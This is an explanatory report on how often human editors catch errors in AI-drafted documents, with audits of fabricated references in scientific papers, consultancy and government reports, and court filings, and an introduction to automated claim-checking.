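Editors catch some of the errors in a finished draft, but how often they catch an error depends heavily on what it is. When researchers tracked individual mistakes in AI drafts, the share of people who corrected a given mistake ranged from 1 in 13 to 5 in 6. Most experiments use short texts and give people the source to compare with, so checking is easier than it would be for a long report on an unfamiliar subject.

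### Short drafts with the source in view

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* describes an experiment in which 30 beginners produced audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Each person worked on five YouTube videos of about two minutes, describing one from scratch and editing AI drafts for the other four. Two drafts came from a bare instruction to describe the scene, and two from a system that followed professional guidelines. The video played beside the draft, so participants could check a sentence by rewatching a few seconds.

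Most editors missed the subtle mistakes. A draft for an origami tutorial told the viewer to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90, and one of 13 editors corrected it. In a neuroscience lesson, the draft said a circle surrounded the centre of a neuron, when it surrounded the centre of one part of the cell. Two of 15 editors changed the sentence, and one of them only deleted the word "center". Editors did correct a more obvious mistake, in which the draft called a horizontal fold diagonal.

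Both drafts of a recipe video left out half a teaspoon of baking powder, although the amount appeared prominently on screen.

| Starting point | People who included the baking powder |
|---|---|
| Blank page | 14 of 16 |
| More careful AI draft | 5 of 8 |
| Weaker AI draft | 1 of 6 |

People who started with a blank page had to watch the screen to find anything to say, while editors could check the sentences they already had. That may explain the difference between 14 of 16 and 5 of 8, but the groups were small and the difference could easily be due to chance. The result for the weaker draft is harder to explain by chance. The researchers suggest that people can miss even an obvious omission when a draft needs many other corrections.

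On the easier videos, people took 14 minutes on average to edit the better draft and 38 minutes to write from scratch. By the researchers' measure, about 93% of the better drafts remained unchanged. A few edits added errors. One person changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", though the video showed only an unnamed red sauce.

Doctors did better with a more obvious error. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians edited AI drafts of discharge notes. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians (83%) deleted it and the least experienced left it in, but this result covers only a single error.

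The audit also found six omissions. All six physicians had also written notes on those cases by hand, and 21 of the 36 handwritten notes lacked the same item. The doctors may not have thought it worth recording, so an omission that survives editing is not necessarily an editing failure.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects several other results for professionals. Two physicians judged whether a clinical note contained an error, which is easier than finding the error, and were right 81% and 69% of the time. In another study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which Fox and colleagues treat as an optimistic upper bound. Twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words, averaging 61.8%, when the surrounding text showed that something was missing.

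The 60% catch rate in the earlier example of 200 claims is therefore plausible for a professional who has the source at hand, but far too high for a beginner trying to notice that a draft takes the wrong angle.

### Lines that reporters spoke on camera

A person who works closely with a text may still not object to it. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) followed five student journalists for 14 weeks as they used a tool built on GPT-4 to turn news articles into scripts for short social media videos. The students usually edited about half of the script, then acted it out and filmed it. A journalism faculty member reviewed the result as editor.

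In the 26 videos, the editor found 15 major problems, which meant filming everything again, and 19 minor ones. She traced 11 of the major problems and 15 of the minor ones to the AI tool. The students had spoken all of these lines on camera. When the researchers asked why they had kept phrases such as "a little bird told me", the students typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional television journalists who tried the tool also accepted poor suggestions.

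The students used the tool for 20 of the 26 videos, or 77%, and those videos had 73% of the major problems and 79% of the minor ones. The figures therefore don't show that the tool's scripts were worse than the students' own. The share of problems that the students caught is unknown, because nobody counted the ones they fixed before filming. Most of the problems concerned tone, length or clarity. The most common major problem was a script that sounded like an advertisement, and the editor's list includes missing facts but no plainly false statements.

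It took a second person, who hadn't worked on the script, to object that it sounded like an advertisement, even though journalists learn to be critical of what they are told and should notice this more easily than a wrong date. The students' first videos all needed major changes, but some later ones needed none, partly because the students had learned what the tool tended to get wrong.

*An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022) compared editing summaries with writing them from scratch. Seventy-two freelancers with experience in writing, journalism or communication each summarised ten short texts, either Reddit posts or British news articles. Some started with a blank box and others with a summary by a person or by Pegasus, a model that is now long obsolete. Nobody knew where the summaries came from. Other people then rated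 the results from 1 to 7.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary, unedited | 4.65 | 4.19 |
| AI summary after editing | 5.48 | 5.31 |
| Written from scratch | 5.76 | 5.58 |

Editing improved the AI summaries a lot, but they were still slightly worse than summaries written from scratch. The gap was almost the same for news and Reddit posts, although it was statistically significant only for the Reddit posts. For news, editing an AI summary was faster than writing one from scratch.

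According to Lai and colleagues, a draft helped when participants lacked knowledge of the subject, but not when the draft contained inaccurate information. People who lack that knowledge, and so could benefit from a draft, are also less likely to notice when it is inaccurate. The ratings measured overall quality, not how many false statements the editors removed.

### Trust in a suggestion

Researchers have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong, since long before language models existed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on AI risks, people may do this because they overlook those signs or because they consider the system's judgment better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias.

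*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Experience of the radiologist | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
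|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These specialists could see the image, and a wrong suggestion still led most of them to a wrong rating. Some might have misjudged the same images without any suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure of automation bias, which counts only cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. Rating an image also differs from editing a draft, because it involves a single number rather than a long text.

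An editor would probably also be misled by a wrong first draft from a colleague. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried.

This pull of a first version is called anchoring, and it can affect wording as well as facts. In the audio description study, the weaker draft for a Disney clip referred to Rapunzel as "the woman". One editor added an action that the draft had left out, but still wrote "The woman is hiding behind the clothes hanger". Another participant preferred to work without a draft because having one caused "bias for observation". The International AI Safety Report cites a study in which a chatbot's writing suggestions shifted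 both the opinions in people's writing and their own opinions.

Anchoring also makes a second editor less useful. If two editors each catch 60% of the errors independently, together they catch about 84%. If the draft misleads them both in the same places, the total stays near 60%. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) points out a similar problem in data labelling. Reviewers who have seen the same AI suggestions may agree because of those suggestions, which can make the data look better than it is.

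There is little direct evidence that fluent prose makes all this worse, though it seems natural that it would. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested. The closest evidence is Hazra and colleagues' finding that people edited AI abstracts more lightly, but a readable abstract may need less editing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on knowledge work in which people with fluent AI help felt that they understood a great deal but learned the least. An editor with the same false confidence would be a poor judge of which sentences to check.

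### Drafts that are nearly always right

If almost everything in a draft is correct, an editor will find few errors for the time spent checking. At five minutes per claim, the pace of the students who tested HalluHard's automatic judge, an editor who checked every claim would come across an error about every four hours if 2% of the claims were wrong, and about every 17 hours if 0.5% were.

In practice, editors look up only what they doubt, and as drafts improve, a smaller share of those doubts are justified. Imagine an editor who doubts 60% of the wrong claims and 5% of the right ones. In a draft with 200 claims, four of them wrong, the editor will doubt about 2.4 wrong claims and 9.8 right ones, so about one doubt in five is justified. If a better model makes one error instead of four, only about one doubt in 18 is justified. The editor then learns that looking things up is usually a waste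 of time. Changing the doubted claims without looking them up would be worse, because it would spoil far more claims than it corrected.

The evidence that people check less as a system becomes more accurate is mostly indirect. The International AI Safety Report notes that people who monitor automated systems, for example in aviation, tend to overlook problems the system doesn't flag. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Dratsch and colleagues likewise used ten correct suggestions to build trust, but every radiologist saw them, so the results don't show how much difference those suggestions made.

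An editor who has worked with one model for months is likely to have seen its strengths first. People can also trust a model too little. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it did better than humans overall. A single embarrassing error might make an editor much more careful for a while, or lead them to give up on drafts that were mostly good.

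### Errors that leave nothing to notice

An editor can look up a false statement in a draft, but has nothing to look up when a statement is missing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) illustrates this with legal drafting. A lawyer can check an invented citation against a database of cases, but nothing in the draft shows that it left out the precedent that decides the matter. To find out, the lawyer has to repeat the research the tool was supposed to do. A New York judge has called such omissions a major problem with AI-generated filings, some of which ignore appeal court rulings that bind the judge.

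Omissions are also common. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors made by AI systems that write up medical consultations.

Fox and colleagues tested AI reviewers, not human editors, but their experiment helps explain the difficulty. They removed, added or altered a fact in clinical notes, then asked the reviewers to score the notes. When a fact had been added or altered, the reviewers scored the flawed version below the clean one in 79% to 94% of cases. When a fact had been removed, they did so in only 50% to 63% of cases, which is close to chance. Fox and colleagues argue that a reviewer who is asked whether anything is missing has nothing to check. When they had the AI first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, it found more of the omissions, but still fewer than half. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*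 (Litvak, 2026) reports a similar result for 100 errors planted in psychology papers, where all seven errors that no AI reviewer caught were omissions.

People sometimes find omissions more easily than false statements. Five of eight editors restored the baking powder in the recipe, while only one of 13 corrected the angle in the origami tutorial. The recipe's draft gave no sign of the missing ingredient, but the video showed it in writing. An editor who goes through the source may therefore easily find an omission that would be nearly impossible to find from the draft alone. When a model has written an article from a prompt, the missing item may be in a document the editor has never heard of.

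### Reviewers who catch more

Expertise helps editors catch errors, but it isn't enough on its own. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, and only the least experienced emergency physician kept the invented splint. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. In the study by Hazra and colleagues, authors with a PhD changed AI abstracts more extensively than other authors did. But even the best group of radiologists was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

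The editor's expertise also has to match the task. Wang and colleagues suggest that the journalists deferred to the tool because they were new to making short videos and treated it as the expert. A specialist in labour law who edits a draft on tax law may be in much the same position.

An editor's attitude to AI may matter even more than their background. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check suggested values for companies' carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Each person saw ten suggestions, supposedly from an AI. Their attitude to AI, measured a week earlier in an apparently unrelated survey, predicted their performance better than demographic factors did. Sceptics caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, so they weren't simply rejecting every suggestion.

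An editor who has the source can find errors that careful reading alone would not reveal. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI summary gave worsening disease as the reason for increasing a patient's diabetes medication. A clinician checked the full record and found that the doctor had increased the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well. The blood test that would have shown a worsening hadn't been done. The invented reason is medically sensible, so someone reading only the summary would have no cause to question it.

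The effort that checking takes also affects how many errors an editor corrects. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who had to supply the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion corrected fewer errors than those who only had to mark it as wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites related findings that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. An editor who doubts a sentence in a long report may have to find a source, read it and rewrite the paragraph, while leaving the sentence alone takes no effort. Letting the editor mark the sentence for someone else to resolve might help.

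*Stuck on Suggestions* describes mixed evidence on whether having more time helps. Some studies found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, and others found that they relied on it less. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which anchoring became stronger when people had less time to decide.

Reviewers can use limited time better if they know what usually goes wrong. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI notes most often left out patients' worries and social circumstances, normal findings, and reported symptoms. It recommends that doctors who can't review everything concentrate on these omissions and watch for plausible diagnoses that nobody discussed. For an article written by a current model, real citations that don't support their claims belong near the top of a list of errors to check for. But such a list can go out of date with the next version of the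 model.

### Warnings, highlights and rewards

Telling editors that an AI wrote a text may not change their editing much. Hazra and colleagues told some authors whether a person or an AI had written the abstract they were editing. This had only a minor effect on how much they changed the AI abstracts, and a clearer effect on the human-written ones, which they edited less when they knew the source. In interviews, authors connected disclosure with a sense of accountability, but the experiment didn't count errors, so it doesn't show whether the label helped anyone find them.

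A label gives the editor a reason to distrust the whole text without indicating which of its 200 claims to distrust.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighting, which points editors to particular words, in a study with 42 professional translators. In the main experiment, 24 of them edited machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. One group worked without highlights. A second saw highlights on words that a trained error detector had flagged, and a third on words for which the translation model's predictions were uncertain. The fourth saw highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed, which is close to the best highlighting one could hope for.

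Even those highlights did not make the translators consistently faster. Two thirds of them took up to twice as long on medical texts with highlights as they later did without them, while two thirds worked up to three times as fast on social media posts. The subject, the language and the individual translator's speed all made a difference. Human-made and automatic highlights had only modestly different effects, so a more accurate detector might not help editors much. But the study had three translators per condition in each language, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

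The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements, and all three kinds of highlighting marked most of them. But people tend to overlook what an automated system doesn't flag, so highlights could make an editor less likely to notice the errors that aren't marked. And when a system raises too many false alarms, people start to ignore it.

Explanations from the AI aren't a reliable remedy either. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Quoting the source next to each claim would probably make checking easy enough, but a paragraph of fluent justification might only add text that the editor accepts without checking. The paper also notes that people rely less on an AI's answer if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it.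 For a whole document, that would mean the person writes a draft before seeing the AI's.

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. The International AI Safety Report says that the size of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. A bonus for a short online task is a weak substitute for professional responsibility, so editors who sign their names might be more careful than the participants were. But people whose reputations were at stake have also approved documents with serious errors.

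The report finds more promise in measures that make people think slowly and deliberately, and in giving them accurate expectations of a system's performance. Because early experience strongly shapes later behaviour, an organisation could show new editors several drafts with known errors before they start, so that they see the model's weaknesses as early as its strengths.

### Editing outside the laboratory

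Simulations differ from ordinary editing in ways that affect the results in both directions. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, compared with 2% in the example of 200 claims, so participants had more opportunity to become suspicious. Participants also face no consequences if they miss an error, whereas an editor at a newspaper or a consultancy has more to lose but may have several other drafts to finish the same day.

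Participants in experiments usually have to use the draft, but people doing real work often reject it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In the trials in working clinics, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and they edited nearly all of the ones they used before sending them. An experiment in which everyone has to use every draft may therefore overestimate how many errors reach patients. But the amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors remain, since a doctor can rewrite the greeting and miss a wrong dose.

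Short experiments also miss changes that take months. The International AI Safety Report cites a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. Researchers don't yet know whether editors lose skills in the same way. If they do, the people who have edited the most AI drafts could become worse at finding their errors.

An editor's catch rate also depends on how conspicuous the errors are. Suppose a draft contains two conspicuous errors, which the editor catches 80% of the time, and two subtle ones, which the editor catches 10% of the time. On average the editor finds 1.8 of the four, or 45%, and misses 2.2. If a newer model makes only the two subtle errors, the editor's catch rate falls to 10%, and an average of 1.8 errors remain.

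| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 4 | 2 |
| Errors the editor finds | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Errors left after editing | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Catch rate | 45% | 10% |

The newer model's drafts have half as many errors as the older model's, but the edited articles have only 18% fewer. With the newer model, the editor finds an error in about one article out of five and could easily conclude that the drafts are almost clean, even though nine errors reach readers for every one the editor finds.

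## What has happened when AI-drafted documents were published?

Scientific papers offer the best evidence of which errors survive until publication, because researchers can check whether each cited work exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 alone in the four collections they studied.

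### How to count invented references

A program searched two large catalogues of academic work for each reference's title, allowing for small differences in wording, and matched 95.1% of the references. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove items that weren't academic works and to repair titles that the program had misread, which left 1.54% without a match. They looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted a title if a clearly matching record came up, or if several papers cited a work with that title.

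Some real references fail all these steps, for example because no catalogue covers the journal. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that share as the normal failure rate and counted only the excess. If 0.5% of references had failed before ChatGPT and 0.9% failed later, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented. This method estimates how many references are invented, but it can't identify which ones.

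| Collection | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (preprints, mainly social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August, so the figure for all of 2025 assumes that the trend continued. Most of that figure comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined a 10% sample and evidently scaled up the result.

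The excess of unmatched references is probably due mostly to AI. It rose most steeply from mid-2024, and on arXiv it was larger in subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44. The same pattern held for individual papers. But these are correlations, and if anything else made real references harder to match after 2022, those references would also be counted as invented.

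Few papers were full of invented references. The share of arXiv papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors take a mix of real and invented references from a model and don't check all of them.

Moderators and journals stopped only a minority of the invented references. arXiv's moderators reject some submissions, although checking references isn't their job. By August 2025 the rate of invented references in rejected manuscripts had reached 2.2%, several times the rate in accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of all the invented references were in submissions that the moderators accepted. The researchers also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references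 remained. Authors, peer reviewers and journal editors had together removed about 15%, far less than the 60% that the editor catches in the example of 200 claims. Only the most influential tenth of biomedical journals had a markedly lower rate.

Affected papers tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last-named authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than authors on comparable papers. Papers by one person or a small team were also affected more often. Someone new to a field is less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar, and a small team has fewer people who might.

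Some invented references now appear in Google Scholar because other papers have repeated them. This makes them harder for an editor to detect. The audit can also miss them, because it counts a title as real if several papers cite it.

### A stricter audit of medical papers

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who searched medical papers for invented references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. A program used the identifier attached to a reference, such as a PubMed number, to fetch the record and compare it with the title given in the paper. When the two didn't match, the program searched four databases for the title and classed the reference as fabricated if none contained it.

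Of 97.1 million references that the team verified, 4,046 were fabricated, in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Fabricated references rose from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025, the twelvefold rise that news reports often mention. The share of papers containing fabricated references rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026.

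Of the papers with fabricated references, 91% had one or two. In the worst case, a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, each tailored to the subject and attributed to real urologists. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when the audit was done.

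In both audits, the steep rise began in mid-2024, but its estimated size differs greatly. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, about 27 times the *Lancet* figure for the end of 2025. The *Lancet* audit certainly missed many. As Practical Neurology notes, the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, and the team estimated how many of its findings were correct (91%) but not how many fabrications it missed. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the program could catch it only if the reference carried a false one. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if other kinds of unmatched reference also became more common.

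Neither audit describes the models of late 2026. The *Lancet* team put the usual delay between submission and publication at 100 to 200 days, so authors submitted many of the papers from early 2026 in the second half of 2025.

The audits also cover more than documents that a model drafted. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that Topaz began his audit after an AI tool added a fabricated source to one of his own papers. He had used the tool for minor tasks such as polishing grammar and formatting, and he learned of the reference when the journal asked about it a few weeks after submission. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he said. When a company found invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the organisers suggested a similarly minor use of AI. Authors might have given a model a partial description of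 a real work and asked for a formatted reference, according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). In both situations, a person could have written every sentence of the paper, and the error would still have come from letting a model rewrite text that was already correct.

### Consultancy reports

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies around the world use agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The following June, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), Transport for London, the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and Swiss Federal Railways told the *Financial Times* that the report described their AI systems wrongly. KPMG then removed the report and began an investigation.

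GPTZero sells software for detecting AI text and checking references, so it benefits from finding such cases, but its *Chasing the Hallucinations* gives a verdict on each of the 45 references. Five were accurate, 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had wrong titles, authors or dates, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also judged whether each source it could trace supported the report's claim.

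| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

A claim could be false even when its reference was accurate. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, while six of the sixteen "hallucinated" ones did. An editor who corrected every title and date would have made the report look much more reliable without removing any of the false claims.

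Many of the claims were based on real documents. The report cited an article as evidence that the Dutch telecoms company KPN used AI agents, but the "agents" in the article were human employees. It also cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway used AI agents, but the press release didn't mention AI. A case study about the Austrian electricity company Verbund drew on an announcement that Verbund was investing in a Swedish start-up, and seems to have confused the two companies. Someone who opened these sources would have seen the problem within minutes.

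GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG did. It infers this, and the use of AI, from the pattern of errors, such as consistently paraphrased titles. The four organisations' complaints are stronger evidence that the claims were false, since they don't depend on how anyone wrote the report. By the time KPMG withdrew the report, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had repeated its claims, and ChatGPT and Gemini had cited it in their answers.

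In 2025 Australia's federal employment department published a report that Deloitte Australia had produced for about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague of his with a book she had never written. Deloitte repaid part of the fee and disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a language model. According to AB magazine, a similar incident occurred at Deloitte Canada a month later, and Deloitte amended the report there too.

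In May 2026, EY Canada recalled a 2025 report in which up to 60% of the references were hallucinated, by one investigation's count. AB magazine points out that the report also contradicted itself. The summary valued the world's loyalty points at more than $200 billion, of which 30% to 50% were unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion. Editors could have found this without looking anything up.

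### A government report on children's health

In May 2025 the White House published a report on children's health by the Make America Healthy Again Commission, a group led by the US health secretary. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies the report cited didn't seem to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them she hadn't written the paper listed under her name. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the errors "formatting issues", and the government replaced the references.

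The government didn't confirm that anyone had used AI. *The Washington Post* inferred it from traces that ChatGPT had apparently left in some of the web links. Correcting an invented reference also takes more than fixing "formatting issues". Somebody has to find out whether the sentence that cited it is true, and looking only for a study that agrees with the sentence is a poor way to do that.

### Court filings

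The longest list of documented cases comes from courts, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check each other's citations and judges publish what they find. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out accusations that no court upheld, except for a few judicial decisions where someone alleged AI use without confirmation. It also leaves out false filings that nobody noticed or that a court dealt with without a written decision.

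In the best-known case, a New York judge penalised two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Later filings often contain several kinds of error. In August 2025, the judge in an Arizona appeal over Social Security benefits found that 12 of the 19 cases cited were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". According to Cronkite News (2025), three of the cases didn't exist, although their citations carried the initials of real judges. The court sanctioned the lawyer.

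A Delaware case shows how a correction can fail even after someone has pointed out the errors. In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd* told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and legal principles. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted the next day that they had revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying its citations, and filed a new version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases, so the new version still misstated the law.

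The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem in the courts. Lee (2026), a barrister, is less optimistic in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. He knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to solve the problem, but his list reached 100 entries in October 2026.

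Both can be right, because a total keeps growing even when the number of new cases falls. About 60% of the cases Charlotin has recorded date from 2026, according to his quarterly figures. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) from Vaquill, a legal software company, uses the same database and counts 207 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October.

The decline could have other causes too. Judges rule some time after a filing, and the most recent decisions may not have reached the database yet. The count also depends heavily on Charlotin. He said in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that maintaining the database was "starting to feel a bit too much" when he was adding five or six cases a day.

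In Lee's list, 64% of the entries concern people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and 18% concern lawyers acting for clients. Lee warns that these figures don't show which group makes errors more often, since nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group submits.

### What the cases can't show

The same problem affects every list of known incidents. The number of recorded cases is

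N = D × e × d

where D is the number of documents drafted with AI, e is the share that still contain a serious error after editing, and d is the share of those that someone catches and records. Only N is known. Charlotin's 376 cases from the third quarter would fit 100,000 AI-assisted filings, with errors in 3.8% of them and a 10% chance of detection. They would equally fit a million filings with errors in 0.075% and a 50% chance of detection. The error rate in the first scenario is 50 times the rate in the second.

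A rising count of reported cases may therefore reflect only that more people are using AI or looking for errors. The KPMG case and the small number of others like it don't show what share of consultancy reports contain invented claims. The audits of scientific papers are better evidence of how common errors are, because they include papers without errors. But their averages also include papers by people who never used a model. If only a fifth of biomedical papers took references from a model, the overall rate of 0.27% would mean a rate of about 1.35% in those papers.

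Researchers often can't tell whether AI caused an error. Lee's list includes suspected and disputed cases, and he stresses that an entry doesn't prove anyone used AI. The *Lancet* team named fraud and paper mills, which sell low-quality or fake manuscripts, as other possible causes. Even when AI use is certain, the model usually isn't known. Social Science Space (2026) found that no model was identified in most of the court incidents up to December 2025. Such cases therefore provide little evidence about any particular version, or about whether the model wrote the whole document or only changed a few lines.

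All these counts also over-represent the errors that are easiest to find. A program can look up millions of titles, but somebody has to read a source to know whether it supports a claim. The Decoder notes that the search for invented references in NeurIPS papers left open whether the papers' content was also false. Zhao and colleagues expect real references cited for claims they don't support to be more common than invented ones. Tests of research agents, such as *OpenBioRQ*, also suggest this. If new models stop inventing references, the audits will show a great improvement even if the number of unsupported claims stays the same.

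### Errors in human-written text

People also get references wrong. CIDRAP reports that the *Lancet* letter cites systematic reviews which found that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error. These errors could range from a misspelled name to a misrepresented finding, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 15.9% rate of unsupported citations in *OpenBioRQ*. Still, an editor can't assume a reference is right just because a person wrote it.

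Fabricated references used to be much rarer. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had them. The *Lancet* team expected papers written with AI to appear mainly from mid-2024 because of the delay before publication, so the 2023 rate is a rough estimate of how often fabricated references, including those from fraud, appeared before AI had much effect. Language models have made them more common, in a literature where smaller errors were already frequent.

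Human writers and editors also let through wrong names, dates and amounts. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classified 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* printed between 2020 and 2023, all to articles that had already passed through a professional newsroom. Of these, 121 fixed a wrong word, 79 a wrong number, 30 a wrong phrase and four a grammatical error. The most common single type of error, with 57 cases, was a wrong name, such as Washington State instead of Oregon.

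The corrections help to compare types of error, but they don't give an error rate, because the researchers didn't count the articles without corrections and a newspaper corrects only the errors it learns about. In 15 cases the writer had the wrong number of digits, such as 2 tons instead of 20,000, and in 11 the wrong unit or period, such as a price per barrel instead of per gallon. In another 23, the writer chose the Japanese characters for a different word that sounds the same. Together these three types made up about a fifth of the corrections.

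The researchers then looked for the same types in 620 false answers from two collections of model errors and found only one. Most of the wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones, and wrong names were often of the same kind as the right ones, such as one former prime minister instead of another. The collections contain fairly short answers from older models, and the errors in one collection were produced on purpose, so current models may differ. But if the pattern holds in longer texts, some of an editor's experience with human writers will help little. An editor can often tell that 2 tons is far too little for a ship's cargo, but 23,000 tons looks as plausible as 28,000.

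## Can software find or prevent unsupported claims?

Software can check every claim in a draft, including those an editor wouldn't think to doubt. The usual method splits the text into individual claims and looks for evidence on each. Other methods ask a model the same question several times, measure signals inside the model, look up references or recalculate numbers. Developers have also tried to stop false claims before they reach the draft.

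### One sentence, step by step

Suppose Anna Lind founded Lind Optics in 1978 and sold it in 1988. A draft contains the sentence "Lind founded the company in 1987 and sold it to a Dutch rival ten years later." A checker would process that sentence in five steps.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Split the sentence into atomic claims | "Lind founded the company in 1987"; "She sold it to a Dutch rival"; "She sold it ten years later" |
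| Make each claim understandable alone | "Anna Lind founded Lind Optics in 1987"; "Anna Lind sold Lind Optics to a Dutch rival"; "Anna Lind sold Lind Optics in 1997" |
| Retrieve evidence | A company history that gives 1978; a news report from 1988 about the sale to a Dutch rival |
| Judge each claim | Contradicted; supported; contradicted |
| Report | One of three claims supported |

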